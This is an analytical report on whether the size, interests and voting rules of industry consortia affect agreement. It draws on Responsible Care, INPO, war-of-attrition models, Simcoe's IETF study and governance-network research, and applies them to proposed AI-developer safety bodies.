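In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members' environmental improvement with that of non-members. They used federal data on toxic releases between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below their estimate of what was normal for a plant of its size and line of business. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

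The companies that joined were larger and better known than those that stayed out, and they polluted more for their size and sector. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership made them improve faster. In their main models, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between companies, but this method estimates the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period. They were therefore more confident that the programme had not sped up improvement than that it had slowed it.

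Pollution across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, and non-members improved faster after 1990 than before. King and Lenox mention that this may be because the programme turned outsiders' attention towards the companies that had not joined. They also warn that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. Still, a bad performer had clear reasons to join. Membership gave it the same badge as the industry's best companies and some protection from critics, without any inspections. Hassabis has said that he expects the prestige of the "frontier" label to attract developers to his standards body, but that prestige would attract careless developers too.

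The programme's record on accidents looks better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. To separate the effect of membership from the kind of company that joins, they used regulatory pressure over pollution, which they assumed influenced a company's decision to join but not its accident rate. That assumption is questionable, because a company under pressure over pollution might well improve its safety too. When they instead matched member plants with similar non-member plants, they estimated a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter as large.

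The programme may have reduced accidents but not routine pollution because a serious accident embarrasses the whole industry, while steady emissions rarely make the news. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one company's accident did more harm to other chemical companies after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry set up the programme. That could be because members became safer, or because the programme protected their reputations whether or not they did.

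By 2002 the programme had replaced its old codes with a management system and added security rules that outsiders verified, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 members needed third-party certification. If the lack of outside checks had been the main weakness, certification should have helped. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Certification clearly did not transform the programme, though accidents are rare enough that the 2018 study could have missed a modest benefit.

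### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. They feared another accident anywhere could close every plant in the country. Walter McCarthy, the head of the utility Detroit Edison, told his fellow chief executives that each operator was "a hostage of every other licensee". Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from this idea.

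By about 2011, INPO was inspecting all 66 US nuclear sites, run by 26 utilities, every 24 months for five to six weeks at a time, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*. Operators lend INPO some of the staff who evaluate other operators' plants, so the inspectors know what to look for. Ellis, a former head of INPO, attributes its success partly to numerical grades, blunt language and the involvement of chief executives, who attend briefings after inspections and meet at a conference. An executive whose plant gets a poor grade has to face people whose businesses depend on how well that plant is run.

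Insurance makes it expensive to resist this pressure. Under US law, if a nuclear accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers, the operators of all the other reactors must contribute. A mutual company, owned by its policyholders, insures the plants themselves. Ellis lists insurance rates among the things that hold operators accountable. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, claims that an American plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, which would make membership all but compulsory in practice.

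INPO's members also answer to a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a plant down. INPO normally keeps its grades confidential, which makes it easier for operators to be frank. But King and Lenox report that it twice passed its assessment to the commission, which carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignores its peers therefore risks being reported to the commission.

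The industry's record since then has been good. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, report no major accident at an American plant after Three Mile Island. They also show that American reactors produced about 91 per cent of their maximum possible output in 2010, up from less than 50 per cent in the early 1970s. They consider INPO a major factor in the improvement, but it is hard to say how much INPO caused, because every operator belongs and nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did for chemicals. Output is also a better measure of efficiency than of safety, though a plant that keeps breaking down does badly on both.

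### What separates the two schemes

Inspection is the most visible difference, but the disappointing results of third-party certification suggest it can't be the only one. The consequences of a bad inspection probably matter more. A nuclear operator faced its peers, its insurers and possibly the regulator, whereas a chemical company that did little under Responsible Care could keep its membership. King and Lenox suggest that industry self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company but do not compete with it. This is also a reason for a consortium to include outsiders, though it needs them more for inspecting companies than for voting.

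Nuclear operators also had more to lose from one another's failures than the chemical companies did, and less to gain from cutting corners. Other power stations could replace nuclear plants, so governments could credibly threaten to close the whole industry. Taylor and Wolak add that regulators limited nuclear plants' revenues, and therefore the profit from taking risks. The chemical companies were protecting a shared reputation, which they could improve with better publicity as well as cleaner plants.

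The schemes also differed in size, which complicates the case for broad membership. Responsible Care had 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996, out of about 1,500 in the industry, and its members owned around a third of the plants. INPO covered every nuclear plant in the country with only 26 utilities. Because INPO covered a larger share of its industry with fewer members, its success fits Olson's theory of small groups at least as well as it fits the case for breadth. Two schemes that differ in so many ways are not enough to show how much of the contrast is due to size.

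Other industries may find INPO hard to copy. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a US commission asked whether oil and gas companies could create a similar body "as a supplement to government oversight", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. The obstacles in *the spill report* were that the oil industry was more fragmented than nuclear power and used more varied technology, that its companies worried about exposing proprietary information, and that collective action raised antitrust concerns.

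AI developers face most of these obstacles too. They compete hard, and nobody limits their revenues. They may fear that one company's disaster will bring strict rules for all of them, but a government that considers AI essential to the economy or to national security can't easily threaten to shut the industry down. A consortium of several hundred technology companies, with no inspectors of its own and no regulator behind it, would resemble Responsible Care much more than INPO.

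## The case that interests and voting rules matter more than numbers

A third view is that committees stall because their members stand to gain or lose from the choice. On this view, headcount matters mainly because new members may bring new interests. Three companies with rival test suites could argue for longer than 120 companies, most of which don't care which suite wins. The decision rule determines whether the members who would lose can block the choice. Most of the evidence comes from committees that write technical standards, chiefly for the internet, so applying it to AI safety is an extrapolation.

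### What members have at stake

Companies that all want a common standard may still fight over which one to adopt. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011), a survey of how industries settle on compatible technology, gives several reasons. A company with many customers on an existing design wants to avoid the cost of changing it. A company whose product is nearly ready gains a head start if the standard matches it, and its rivals gain by delaying the standard until they catch up. A company that owns patents on a proposal may be able to charge everyone else for using it.

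AI developers have plausible counterparts to most of these. A laboratory that has run the same tests for two years can compare its new models with its old ones, and it would lose that comparison if the consortium chose a rival's tests. A company that sells security software would gain from an incident-reporting format that matched the logs its product already keeps. A university would gain or lose much less from either choice.

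### A war of attrition between two firms

Economists often model such a dispute as a war of attrition. In the simplest textbook version, two firms each back a proposal, and the committee can adopt neither until one firm gives way. Both firms lose the same amount for every month without a standard. Suppose each would accept up to 12 months of these losses to have its own proposal adopted instead of its rival's. Holding out for another month is worthwhile only if the rival is likely enough to concede in that time. The expected gain from holding out equals the loss from delay when each firm concedes at a rate of one in twelve per month. Either concession ends the dispute, so it ends at a rate of one in six per month, and the expected delay is 6 months.

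Over those 6 months the two firms together bear 12 months of losses, which equals the winner's gain. The expected delay would double if winning were worth 24 months of losses, and there would be no delay if neither firm cared who won. Six months is an average, and about one dispute in seven would last more than a year.

In this simplified version, the firms are identical and cannot compromise, and the delay achieves nothing because the proposals are equally good.

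Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, drop the assumption that the proposals are equally good. In their model each firm knows the quality of its own proposal but not of its rival's. If the committee adopts a proposal of quality $q$, its sponsor receives $Wq$ and the other firm receives $Lq$, where $W$ is larger than $L$. They measure vested interest by

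$$v = \frac{W-L}{L},$$

so $v = 1$ means that a firm gets twice as much from a standard of given quality if the standard is its own.

A firm that concedes will use its rival's proposal, so the quality of its own makes no difference to what it then receives. A firm that holds out may win with its own proposal, and that is worth more if the proposal is good. Firms with better proposals therefore wait longer. The firm with the worse one concedes first, and the committee ends up with the better of the two. A firm with a proposal of quality $q$ concedes at time

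$$t(q) = \frac{v}{r}\ln\frac{\mu}{K(q)}.$$

Here $r$ is the rate at which firms discount the future, $\mu$ is the average quality of all possible proposals, and $K(q)$ is the part of that average contributed by proposals better than $q$. $K(q)$ shrinks as $q$ rises, which is why good proposals are delayed. The delay is also proportional to $v$, so with almost no vested interest, the committee finds the better proposal almost at once.

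### When a neutral party does better

Early in the contest, waiting is useful because weak proposals drop out. Later, both remaining proposals are probably good, and waiting is most wasteful then because the firms spend a long time finding out which is slightly better. Farrell and Simcoe therefore add a neutral party who knows nothing about the quality of either proposal and only decides how long to let the contest run before choosing one of the two at random.

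To see the size of the effect, we can assume that quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Their formulas then give the average quality of the adopted standard, discounted for delay.

| What a firm gets from its own standard, relative to its rival's of equal quality | Random choice at once | Waiting until a firm concedes | Random choice by a neutral party at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|
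| The same | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 times as much | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Twice as much | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Three times as much | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

At the largest vested interest shown in the table, waiting for a concession is worse than tossing a coin on the first day. The neutral party improves on both methods whenever the firms have a vested interest, and it steps in sooner as that interest grows. If firms discount the future at 10 per cent a year, it steps in after about 14 months in the third row and 10 months in the fourth.

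In the model, a firm with a weak proposal concedes rather than holding out for the coin toss. A rival that is still holding out probably has a better proposal, and the firm would rather use that than win with its own.

Farrell and Simcoe suggest three real-world counterparts to the neutral party. A government agency might set a deadline after which it will choose the standard itself. Members with no proposal of their own might hold the deciding votes, or a large customer might pick a standard that the rest of the market then adopts. The White House's instruction to Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to find consensus before the government stepped in resembles the first, provided that the government sets a date and intends to act on it.

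Such a rule is easiest to adopt before anyone has written a proposal, when rival firms might both accept a cut-off. Once a firm knows it has a good proposal, it wants the contest to run longer than its rival does, so the two are unlikely to agree on one. The planned Standards Authority, whose founders have not announced a decision rule, could still adopt such a rule early. The drawback is that firms that know a coin toss is possible may submit poor proposals in the hope of getting lucky.

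The model is less reassuring about who wins. It assumes that a firm's willingness to wait depends only on the quality of its proposal, though the paper acknowledges that other things could matter. Small firms are often keener than large ones to have any standard, so a war of attrition may favour whatever the large firms propose.

A bigger problem with applying the model to AI safety is that both firms in it would rather have either standard than none, while an AI developer might well prefer no rule on outside testing to any rule its competitors could write. Such a developer loses nothing from delay, so it has no reason to concede. A neutral party can't help either, unless it can impose a rule on a company that doesn't want one, and a voluntary consortium can't do that.

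### Rival camps and members

The two-firm model doesn't include the number of members, but numbers still play some role in the theory. The effect of adding rivals depends on who loses by waiting and how many have to give way.

Klemperer and Bulow (1999), in *The Generalized War of Attrition*, analysed contests with any number of firms. In the case they call standard setting, every firm keeps incurring losses until there is a standard, even after it has given up on its own proposal. When a firm gives up then doesn't depend on how many rivals it has, but the committee still has to wait for all but one firm to give up, which takes longer when there are more firms. In their other case, a firm stops incurring losses once it gives up, and if there is a single prize, all but two firms give up at once. Kambe, in *An N-person war of attrition with the possibility of a noncompromising type*, studies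 contests that end as soon as any one player gives way, as when a group needs a volunteer. A consortium waiting for a first member to disclose an embarrassing incident would be in this position.

Extending the textbook example to these cases, with winning still worth 12 months of losses, gives the following expected delays in months.

| Rival camps | All but one must give way, and all bear the cost to the end | All but one must give way, but those who do stop bearing the cost | Only one must give way |
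|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 13 | 6 | 9 |
| 10 | 23 | 6 | 11 |

The rows show the number of camps. A camp here is a group that backs the same proposal, and it may have one member or sixty. If 120 companies split into two camps that each act as a unit, they belong in the first row. Three laboratories that each insist on their own test belong in the second row, and in the first of the three cases they would take longer to agree than the 120 companies.

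 Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, observes that large standards committees often do consist of a few coalitions of roughly equal strength.

A larger committee may also give each member less reason to hold out for its own technology. Simcoe (2008), in an earlier version of *Standard Setting Committees*, modelled a committee whose members can make concessions and improve their proposals over time. In the model, each member's chance of winning falls as the committee grows, and so does its incentive to hold out. The effect on total delay is ambiguous, because a larger committee also has more proposals to choose from.

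Stalemate is a greater risk when the sides are evenly matched. Myatt argued in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* (2005) that if one side looks stronger from the start, the weaker side may give up immediately. The three companies preparing the Standards Authority are close competitors, so under this theory a quick surrender is unlikely. An alliance with one dominant member might settle sooner, though probably on that member's terms.

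### The evidence from internet standards

The most detailed evidence that interests slow committees down comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet standards body that works by rough consensus. Simcoe gathered the 3,521 drafts that its working groups received between January 1993 and December 2003, and analysed the 2,601 that were revised at least once. As the internet changed from a research network into a commercial one, the share of IETF participants who came from companies rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80 per cent by 2001.

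He measured commercial participation separately for each working group. For every draft, he took the group's mailing list over the previous year and calculated the percentage of email domains that ended in dot-com or dot-net. He called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio, and it averaged 73 per cent.

Comparing commercial and academic groups would be misleading if companies were drawn to harder technical problems, which take longer anyway. The IETF provides a control group because, besides standards, it publishes documents that describe an experiment or give advice on implementation. These go through the same review, often in the same working group, but the IETF doesn't endorse them as standards, so companies have little commercial reason to block them. Standards took an average of 774 days from the first draft to the last revision, compared with 595 days for the non-standards documents.

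The main equation is

$$T_i = \alpha I_i + \beta D_i + \tau D_i I_i + \theta X_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $T_i$ is the number of days that document $i$ took, $I_i$ is 1 for a standard and 0 for a non-standards document, and $D_i$ is the commercial share of the working group. $X_i$ covers other features, such as the year and the technical area, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever remains unexplained. The coefficient $\beta$ shows how delay changes with commercial participation when nobody has much reason to fight. The one of interest is $\tau$, the additional effect for standards.

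| Comparison | Extra days for each percentage point of commercial participation |
|---|---|
| All published documents in the sample | 7.8 |
| Standards and non-standards with similar characteristics | 6.8 |
| Similar documents, comparing only within a working group | 5.4 |
| All published documents, correcting for drafts that changed track | 12.3 |
| Standards alone, without the control group | 4.2 |

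Commercial participation rose by about 30 percentage points, so the main estimate of 7.8 days per point implies nearly eight months of extra deliberation for a typical standard. These figures come from the June 2010 manuscript. Simcoe's December 2008 version gave a range of 5 to 8 days. The *American Economic Review* published the study as *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2012), and its abstract still links the slowdown to conflicts over who would gain and lose.

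The effect was largest for standards close to the applications people use, where companies were introducing new products, and near zero in some other areas. This fits the argument about interests, since companies had less to fight over where the basic protocols were already settled.

Including outsiders to balance companies may also slow agreement. In Simcoe's main comparison, having an academic or non-profit author added about five months to a standard's delay relative to a non-standards document. Simcoe suggests that such authors have less to trade. A company can give way on one standard in return for help with another, but a professor who works on a single standard cannot. The estimate fell to three months and lost statistical significance when he compared documents within the same working group, so it is much less reliable than the result for commercial participation.

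### How far the study supports cause and effect

Simcoe considers his results strong evidence that commercialisation caused delay. The control group supports this claim because it accounts for anything that slows both kinds of document equally, such as a lazy chair or a review backlog. Most of the effect remains when documents are compared within the same working group, which also removes lasting differences between groups.

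The control group is supposed to be free of disputes, but it includes some of the worst ones because authors sometimes move a controversial draft off the standards track to get it published. To correct for this, Simcoe used the first version of each draft, where intended standards tend to include formal terms such as "must" and "shall". The estimate rose to 12.3 days, though with a wide margin of error. About 40 per cent of the drafts were never published, and including them in a further model did not change the main conclusion.

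It's harder to be sure that vested interest is the reason for the delay. Companies weren't randomly assigned to working groups, so they may have joined the groups whose standards mattered most, and people may examine an important standard more carefully even when they don't disagree about who should profit from it. A second measure of vested interest, based on the patents of the companies with proposals before the group, had no clear effect on the gap between standards and other documents. That could be because patents are a poor measure, as Simcoe suggests, but it means the evidence comes largely from email addresses. Long delays could also reflect the time people need to discover whether an idea is worth pursuing. *Learning When to Quit* (Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino, 2018) studies that process using data from the same IETF archive.

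The study provides even less evidence about size. Standards slowed by about 49 days a year over the period, while non-standards documents slowed by 31 days a year. Vested interest can't easily explain the slowdown in non-standards documents, but the organisation's growth might. The main comparison can't test this because it deliberately subtracts whatever affects both kinds of document. It also adjusts for the number of drafts a working group is handling and the volume of its email, but not directly for the number of organisations taking part. The results therefore show that composition probably matters, but they don't rule out an effect of size.

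Simcoe's earlier chapter, *Delay and de jure standardization* (2006), looks at size more directly. It is a preliminary study of how the size, scope and composition of IETF committees relate to the time they take to agree. It documents a marked slowdown that coincided with the commercialisation of the internet. But attendance also grew, from 21 people at the first meeting in 1986 to more than 2,000 at a typical meeting in 2001, so timing alone can't separate the effect of commercialisation from the effect of size.

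### A united fifth of the members

The IETF study can't show how voting rules affect agreement, because all of its working groups used rough consensus. But simple arithmetic shows why the rules should matter. If a fifth of a consortium's members vote against a proposal and everyone else votes for it, the proposal passes under a two-thirds rule but fails under a unanimity rule, however many members there are.

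| Share of votes required | Votes needed from 10 members, with 8 in favour | Votes needed from 100 members, with 80 in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 7 | 67 | Passes |
| Three quarters | 8 | 75 | Passes |
| 85 per cent | 9 | 85 | Fails |

The result is the same at both sizes, and only the margin differs. Under the three-quarters rule, the group of ten has no votes to spare, while the group of 100 can lose five supporters and still pass the proposal.

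Whether growth dilutes the opposition depends on whom the consortium admits. Suppose the group of ten admits 90 new members. If none of them shares the opponents' interests, the opposition shrinks from 20 per cent to 2 per cent and loses under all three rules. If a fifth of them do, the opposition stays at 20 per cent and the result under each rule stays the same. If half of them do, it grows to 47 per cent and can block the proposal even under the two-thirds rule.

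Real voting rules are often more complicated. OASIS, a consortium that writes software standards, requires two thirds of its members to approve a proposal and no more than a quarter to object, according to Farrell and Simcoe. A united fifth of the members can't block a proposal alone, but if another 15 per cent don't vote, only 65 per cent approve and the proposal fails. Size could matter independently of interests in this way, since a consortium of several hundred probably has a larger share of members who aren't paying attention.

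Outvoting a company also doesn't make it comply. A company that loses a vote on a technical standard usually adopts the result anyway, because a product that doesn't work with everyone else's is worth less. Safety rules rarely give companies that reason to comply. Simcoe thinks his findings could extend to certification programmes and codes of conduct, but notes that conflicting interests may show up there as poor compliance or competing standards instead of delay. A consortium could lower its voting threshold to two thirds and adopt a testing rule within weeks, but a fifth of its members might still ignore the rule.

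A consortium's voting rule also depends on its members' interests, because the members have to agree on the rule first. Companies that expect to be in the minority have good reason to ask for a high threshold. If consortia with serious conflicts tend to adopt high thresholds, anyone who simply compares consortia with different rules will blame the rules for deadlocks that the conflicts would have caused anyway.

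### Telling size from interests in AI consortia

An AI consortium could use a control group like the IETF's to test whether numbers or interests slow its work. It could compare a document with little at stake, such as a glossary, with one from the same working group that would cost some members money, such as a minimum period of outside testing. If both take longer as the membership grows, the number of members is probably slowing the work. If the glossary is still finished quickly but the testing rule takes much longer, conflicting interests are the likelier cause.

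New admissions to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which has a long waiting list, offer another way to compare the effects of size and interests. Admitting fifty more small security firms would greatly increase its membership but change its mix of interests only a little. Admitting OpenAI would add a single member with far more to lose from a rule on reporting incidents. A slowdown in the alliance's drafting after the fifty firms joined would be evidence that size matters, while a slowdown after OpenAI joined would be evidence that interests do. Comparing the alliance with the Frontier Model Forum would be much less informative, because the two differ in size, interests and purpose all at once.

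Isolating the effect of a voting rule would require a consortium to change the rule while keeping the same members and voting on the same kind of proposal. Even one such change would be useful evidence if the members had not made it to get a particular draft passed.

All these comparisons need dated drafts and a record of who objected to them. Simcoe could do his study because the IETF keeps its drafts and mailing lists in public archives. A consortium that handles confidential reports of security failures will have good reasons not to publish everything, but it could release the dates and objections without the reports.

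## What studies of governance networks find about size

Researchers in public administration study governance networks, which are groups of independent organisations that pursue a shared goal without a common superior. Examples include the hospitals, charities and public agencies that jointly care for a city's mentally ill residents, and the police forces and social services that work together to prevent crime. As in an AI consortium, nobody can order the members to agree. Some of this research considers how many organisations take part, so it bears on the dispute about consortium size. But few of the networks consist of competing companies, and most of the studies measure something other than agreement, so any conclusion drawn from them about AI developers is an inference.

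### Three ways to run a network

Much of this research uses a theory that Provan and Kenis (2008) set out in *Modes of Network Governance*. They define a network as three or more legally independent organisations that work towards a collective goal as well as their own. No member owns or commands the others, and members follow the rules voluntarily.

A network can take one of three basic forms. Under shared governance, the members run the network themselves, often through regular meetings, and have roughly equal power over joint decisions even if some are much larger than others. In a network with a lead organisation, one member coordinates all major activities and decisions, as a big manufacturer might do for its suppliers or a hospital for local health services. The third form uses a network administrative organisation, which exists only to run the network and doesn't do the members' kind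 of work. It may be a single coordinator, or an office with a director, staff and a board drawn from the membership.

Provan and Kenis expect each form to work best under different conditions.

| Condition | Shared governance | Lead organisation | Network administrative organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Most members trust one another | Few members trust one another, but they trust the leader | Moderately widespread |
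| Number of members | Few | Moderate | Moderate to many |
| Agreement on the network's goals | High | Moderately low | Moderately high |
| Need for network-level skills | Low | Moderate | High |

In this theory, the level of trust depends on how many members trust one another, and that trust need not be deep. Network-level skills are those the network as a whole needs, such as monitoring quality, settling disputes or dealing with a government. Members may lack these skills, but a central body can hire people who have them.

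Provan and Kenis think shared governance is most likely to work with fewer than six to eight organisations. They take this range from research on small groups and stress that no specific number is correct. In a small network, everyone can meet to deal with a problem. With 10 or 20 members, they expect people either to neglect the network's problems or to spend a lot of time coordinating.

Counting the pairs of members supports the general idea, though not the exact range. Six members form 15 pairs, eight form 28 and twenty form 190. If a central body deals with each member separately, twenty members need only twenty links. Provan and Kenis add that a network should work with more members if they trust one another, while members spread over a wide area will find it hard to meet often.

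So the theory predicts trouble for large networks that try to run themselves without a central body, not for large networks in general. Such networks may achieve little, break up or change to another form of governance. Centralising has drawbacks too. A lead organisation can make decisions quickly, but other members may lose interest, and the network may start to serve the leader's own needs. Members may come to see an administrative organisation as a bureaucracy. Shared governance keeps everybody involved, but members may tire of it and leave most of the work to a few.

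### How far researchers have tested the theory

Provan and Kenis based their propositions on earlier studies and their own observations, and did not test them in the article. Fifteen years later, Kenis co-wrote a review of the empirical work that had followed, *Modes of network governance revisited* (van den Oord et al., 2023). The review started with 1,357 articles that cited the theory and kept 184 that studied the governance of whole networks. Only six of these considered all four conditions. The review called the evidence on what explains the choice of form "small and primarily anecdotal" and said that all eight propositions still needed to be verified.

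The limit of six to eight members has particularly little support. Among the studies that dealt with a single form of governance, only 12 examined shared governance, compared with 35 on lead organisations and 50 on network administrative organisations. Five of the 12 considered size. The limit therefore remains a rule of thumb from research on groups of people, and organisations may behave differently. A company's delegate, for example, may have to ask head office before changing position.

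About 77 per cent of the 184 studies used data from a single period, so they could not follow a network as it grew. The few that traced changes in governance don't all show the same pattern. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions moved from informal shared governance to a lead organisation and then to a network administrative organisation, in the direction Provan and Kenis expected. Another network moved partly in the opposite direction, from a lead organisation to a mixture of leadership and shared governance, as its members rebuilt trust in one another.

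### Results from health, crime prevention and education

*A Preliminary Theory of Interorganizational Network Effectiveness* (Provan and Milward, 1995), an influential early study, compared mental health services in four US cities. It measured success by how clients fared, using information from samples of clients, their families and their case managers. According to later accounts, adequate funding was necessary for success but did not guarantee it, and stable networks did better. The study is also cited as evidence for central coordination. Four cities are too few to separate the effect of size from the effects of funding, stability and governance.

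In *Zijn veiligheidshuizen effectief?*, Mannak, Moors and Raab (2012) studied a larger sample, the 39 Safety Houses in the Netherlands, which are local partnerships for preventing crime. They used qualitative comparative analysis to look for combinations of conditions that the successful cases shared. The effective Safety Houses were at least three years old, were very stable, and had a centrally integrated structure. They also had either plenty of resources or a neutral coordinator to run the network.

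Size does not appear in that list, but this is weak evidence that it has no effect. *Combining structure, governance, and context* (Raab, Mannak and Cambré, 2015) used the same 39 partnerships to extend Provan and Milward's model, and concentrated on integration, resources, stability and the form of governance. An analysis of those conditions can't show whether the number of members also matters.

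Wang's *Exploring the Determinants of Network Effectiveness* (2016), a study of 22 neighbourhood networks of public, business and civic organisations in Beijing, offers some support for small self-governing networks. Several combinations of conditions worked equally well. According to a later summary by Shumate and colleagues, self-governing networks could be effective if they were small.

*Network Effectiveness in Context* (Shumate, Dougherty and colleagues, 2021) examined size more directly, in 26 American education networks with between 8 and 102 member organisations. For each network, it compared fourth- and eighth-grade reading scores and high-school graduation rates with results predicted from trends in similar districts of the same state, adjusting for pupils' poverty and ethnicity and the number of pupils per teacher. This is a better test than asking members whether they think their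 network works.

The published abstract of *Network Effectiveness in Context* reports three successful combinations:

- ample local resources, decentralised governance and a joint project, with no condition on size
- ample local resources and a smaller network whose members learned from one another and coordinated their existing services
- scarcer resources, decentralised governance and a larger network whose members learned from one another but did not coordinate their services in this way.

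Small size therefore helps in one combination and large size in another. The success of a large, decentralised network counts against Provan and Kenis, who would have recommended a central body, but only one of the 26 networks in the August 2021 draft fitted that combination. The draft also set no condition on size for networks whose members both learned from one another and coordinated their services, while the published version requires a smaller network. With so few cases behind each combination, the findings on size could easily depend on how the researchers classified one or two networks.

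### Four decades of growth at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force offers a longer record, and its participants include many competing companies. *Internet Fragmentation, Political Structuring, and Organizational Concentration in Transnational Engineering Networks* (Weyrauch and Winzen, 2021) examines whether the network of engineers behind the task force's standards was breaking up. The study covers people who wrote Requests for Comments, the series in which the task force publishes standards and other technical documents, from 1969 to 2018. It treats two people as connected if they wrote a document together.

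Weyrauch and Winzen found little sign that the network was declining, either by losing authors or because its authors had stopped working together. The number of authors grew rapidly after 1991 and reached about a thousand a year. The average number of connections per author in a year also rose, from about one to about four.

The network's density, the share of possible pairs of authors who actually worked together, fell as the network grew. This was almost inevitable, because each new author added a possible pair with every existing one. From 1995 density stayed at about 1 per cent while the number of authors kept rising, so collaboration roughly kept pace with growth. The researchers also checked whether engineers were dividing along political lines, for example by choosing co-authors from countries with similar regimes. They found only weak and inconsistent effects, most of which disappeared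 when they excluded authors based in the United States.

Influence became more uneven as the network grew, though. The six most frequent corporate contributors supplied about a quarter of the authors in the early 1990s and more than 35 per cent by 2018. The gap between the best-connected participants and the typical one also widened. Weyrauch and Winzen suggest that growth may be partly responsible, because only companies with a lot of staff can take part widely in an organisation with more than 100 working groups. The IETF's history suggests that new members may not reduce the founders' influence as much as supporters of a broad AI consortium hope, even if the consortium charges no membership fees.

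Co-authorship data show that two people worked together, but not whether everyone else accepted the result or how long that took. The data also omit proposals abandoned because of disputes, since these never became Requests for Comments. Simcoe found that, during part of the same period, IETF standards were taking longer to finish. The two findings are compatible because a network can keep growing while each agreement takes longer to reach.

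Companies also had a good reason to stay. Weyrauch and Winzen argue that endorsement by a large and reputable network is more valuable to the company whose proposal wins. An AI developer would probably value endorsement of its test method too, but it would have less reason to stay in a consortium that wanted to delay its next model.

### Hard problems, missing failures and the wrong outcome

Even a much larger set of studies like these could be misleading about the effect of size, partly because large networks may take on harder problems. Suppose that networks of any size succeed 80 per cent of the time on narrow problems and 40 per cent of the time on broad ones. If nine in ten small networks work on narrow problems and nine in ten large networks work on broad ones, 76 per cent of the small networks will succeed and only 44 per cent of the large ones. A researcher who compared the two groups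 would see a gap of 32 percentage points, even though size had no effect.

The bias can also run in the opposite direction. Provan and Kenis mention that a self-governing network may attract new members because it works well. A researcher who studied it after it had grown might credit its success to its size.

Studies of existing networks also usually miss those that failed, because a network that broke up in its first year has no director to interview and no recent results to measure. Suppose 100 small and 100 large networks start work, and disagreements destroy half of the large ones within a year. If the surviving large networks do as well as the small ones, a later survey will find no difference between them, even though size greatly raised the risk of collapse. The same problem makes it hard to interpret the finding that effective Safety Houses were at least three years old. Partnerships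 may improve with practice, or the bad ones may not last three years.

The most serious problem with applying these studies to AI consortia is that they mostly measure effectiveness rather than consensus. Provan and Kenis treat agreement on goals as a condition that helps a network succeed, but they think a lead organisation can get results even when agreement is fairly low, because it makes most of the decisions itself. A network could therefore raise reading scores while its members still disagreed. It could also reach full agreement without achieving anything. The chemical companies in Responsible Care all accepted the same codes, but King and Lenox found no evidence that their pollution fell faster as a result.

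Success also depends on who judges it. In *What Works for Whom?* (2026), a study of networks for improving the business environment in China, Jie and Hu warn that networks may satisfy their superiors while failing the clients they are supposed to serve. An AI consortium could have a similar problem if it agreed on a weak standard to satisfy a government that had demanded consensus.

### The four conditions in AI bodies of three sizes

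Despite those reservations, Provan and Kenis's conditions can help in thinking about how to run an AI consortium. The table applies them to the three companies preparing the Standards Authority, to a hypothetical body of six frontier developers, and to a 120-company alliance like the Open Secure AI Alliance. All the entries are inferences, and those on trust are little more than guesses.

| Condition | Three companies | Six developers | 120 companies |
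|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Uncertain, since all three are close rivals | Probably uneven | Probably low, since many members hardly know one another |
| Number of members | Favours shared governance | At the edge of what shared governance can handle | Favours a separate administrative body |
| Agreement on goals | High on preventing disasters, lower on how to test | Depends on which developers join | Probably high on security tools, lower on disclosing failures |
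| Need for network-level skills | High if the body tests models | High if the body tests models | High if the body handles confidential reports |

Of Provan and Kenis's conditions, only the small number of members clearly favours shared governance for the three companies. They could probably run the group themselves if they just wanted to compare test methods. But testing one another's models and handling incident reports would require specialist staff whom all three trusted, which favours a separate organisation. Provan and Kenis expect such an organisation to work best with at least a moderate number of members, so no form suits the three companies on every condition. The companies seem to be choosing a separate organisation anyway, since they are modelling their body on FINRA. Provan and Kenis also warn that organisations with a similar purpose may be reluctant to share information if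 they compete, so the three companies may find it hard to cooperate even if they all want safer models.

Whether shared governance could still work with six members probably depends on which developers join. Three more companies that keep their models closed might fit in quickly, while three that release open weights could reopen the question of the consortium's purpose. According to the theory, a lead organisation is a better fit when trust and agreement are low, but frontier developers are unlikely to let a rival lead them. A separate administrative body may be the only form they would all accept, even if their disagreements made its job difficult.

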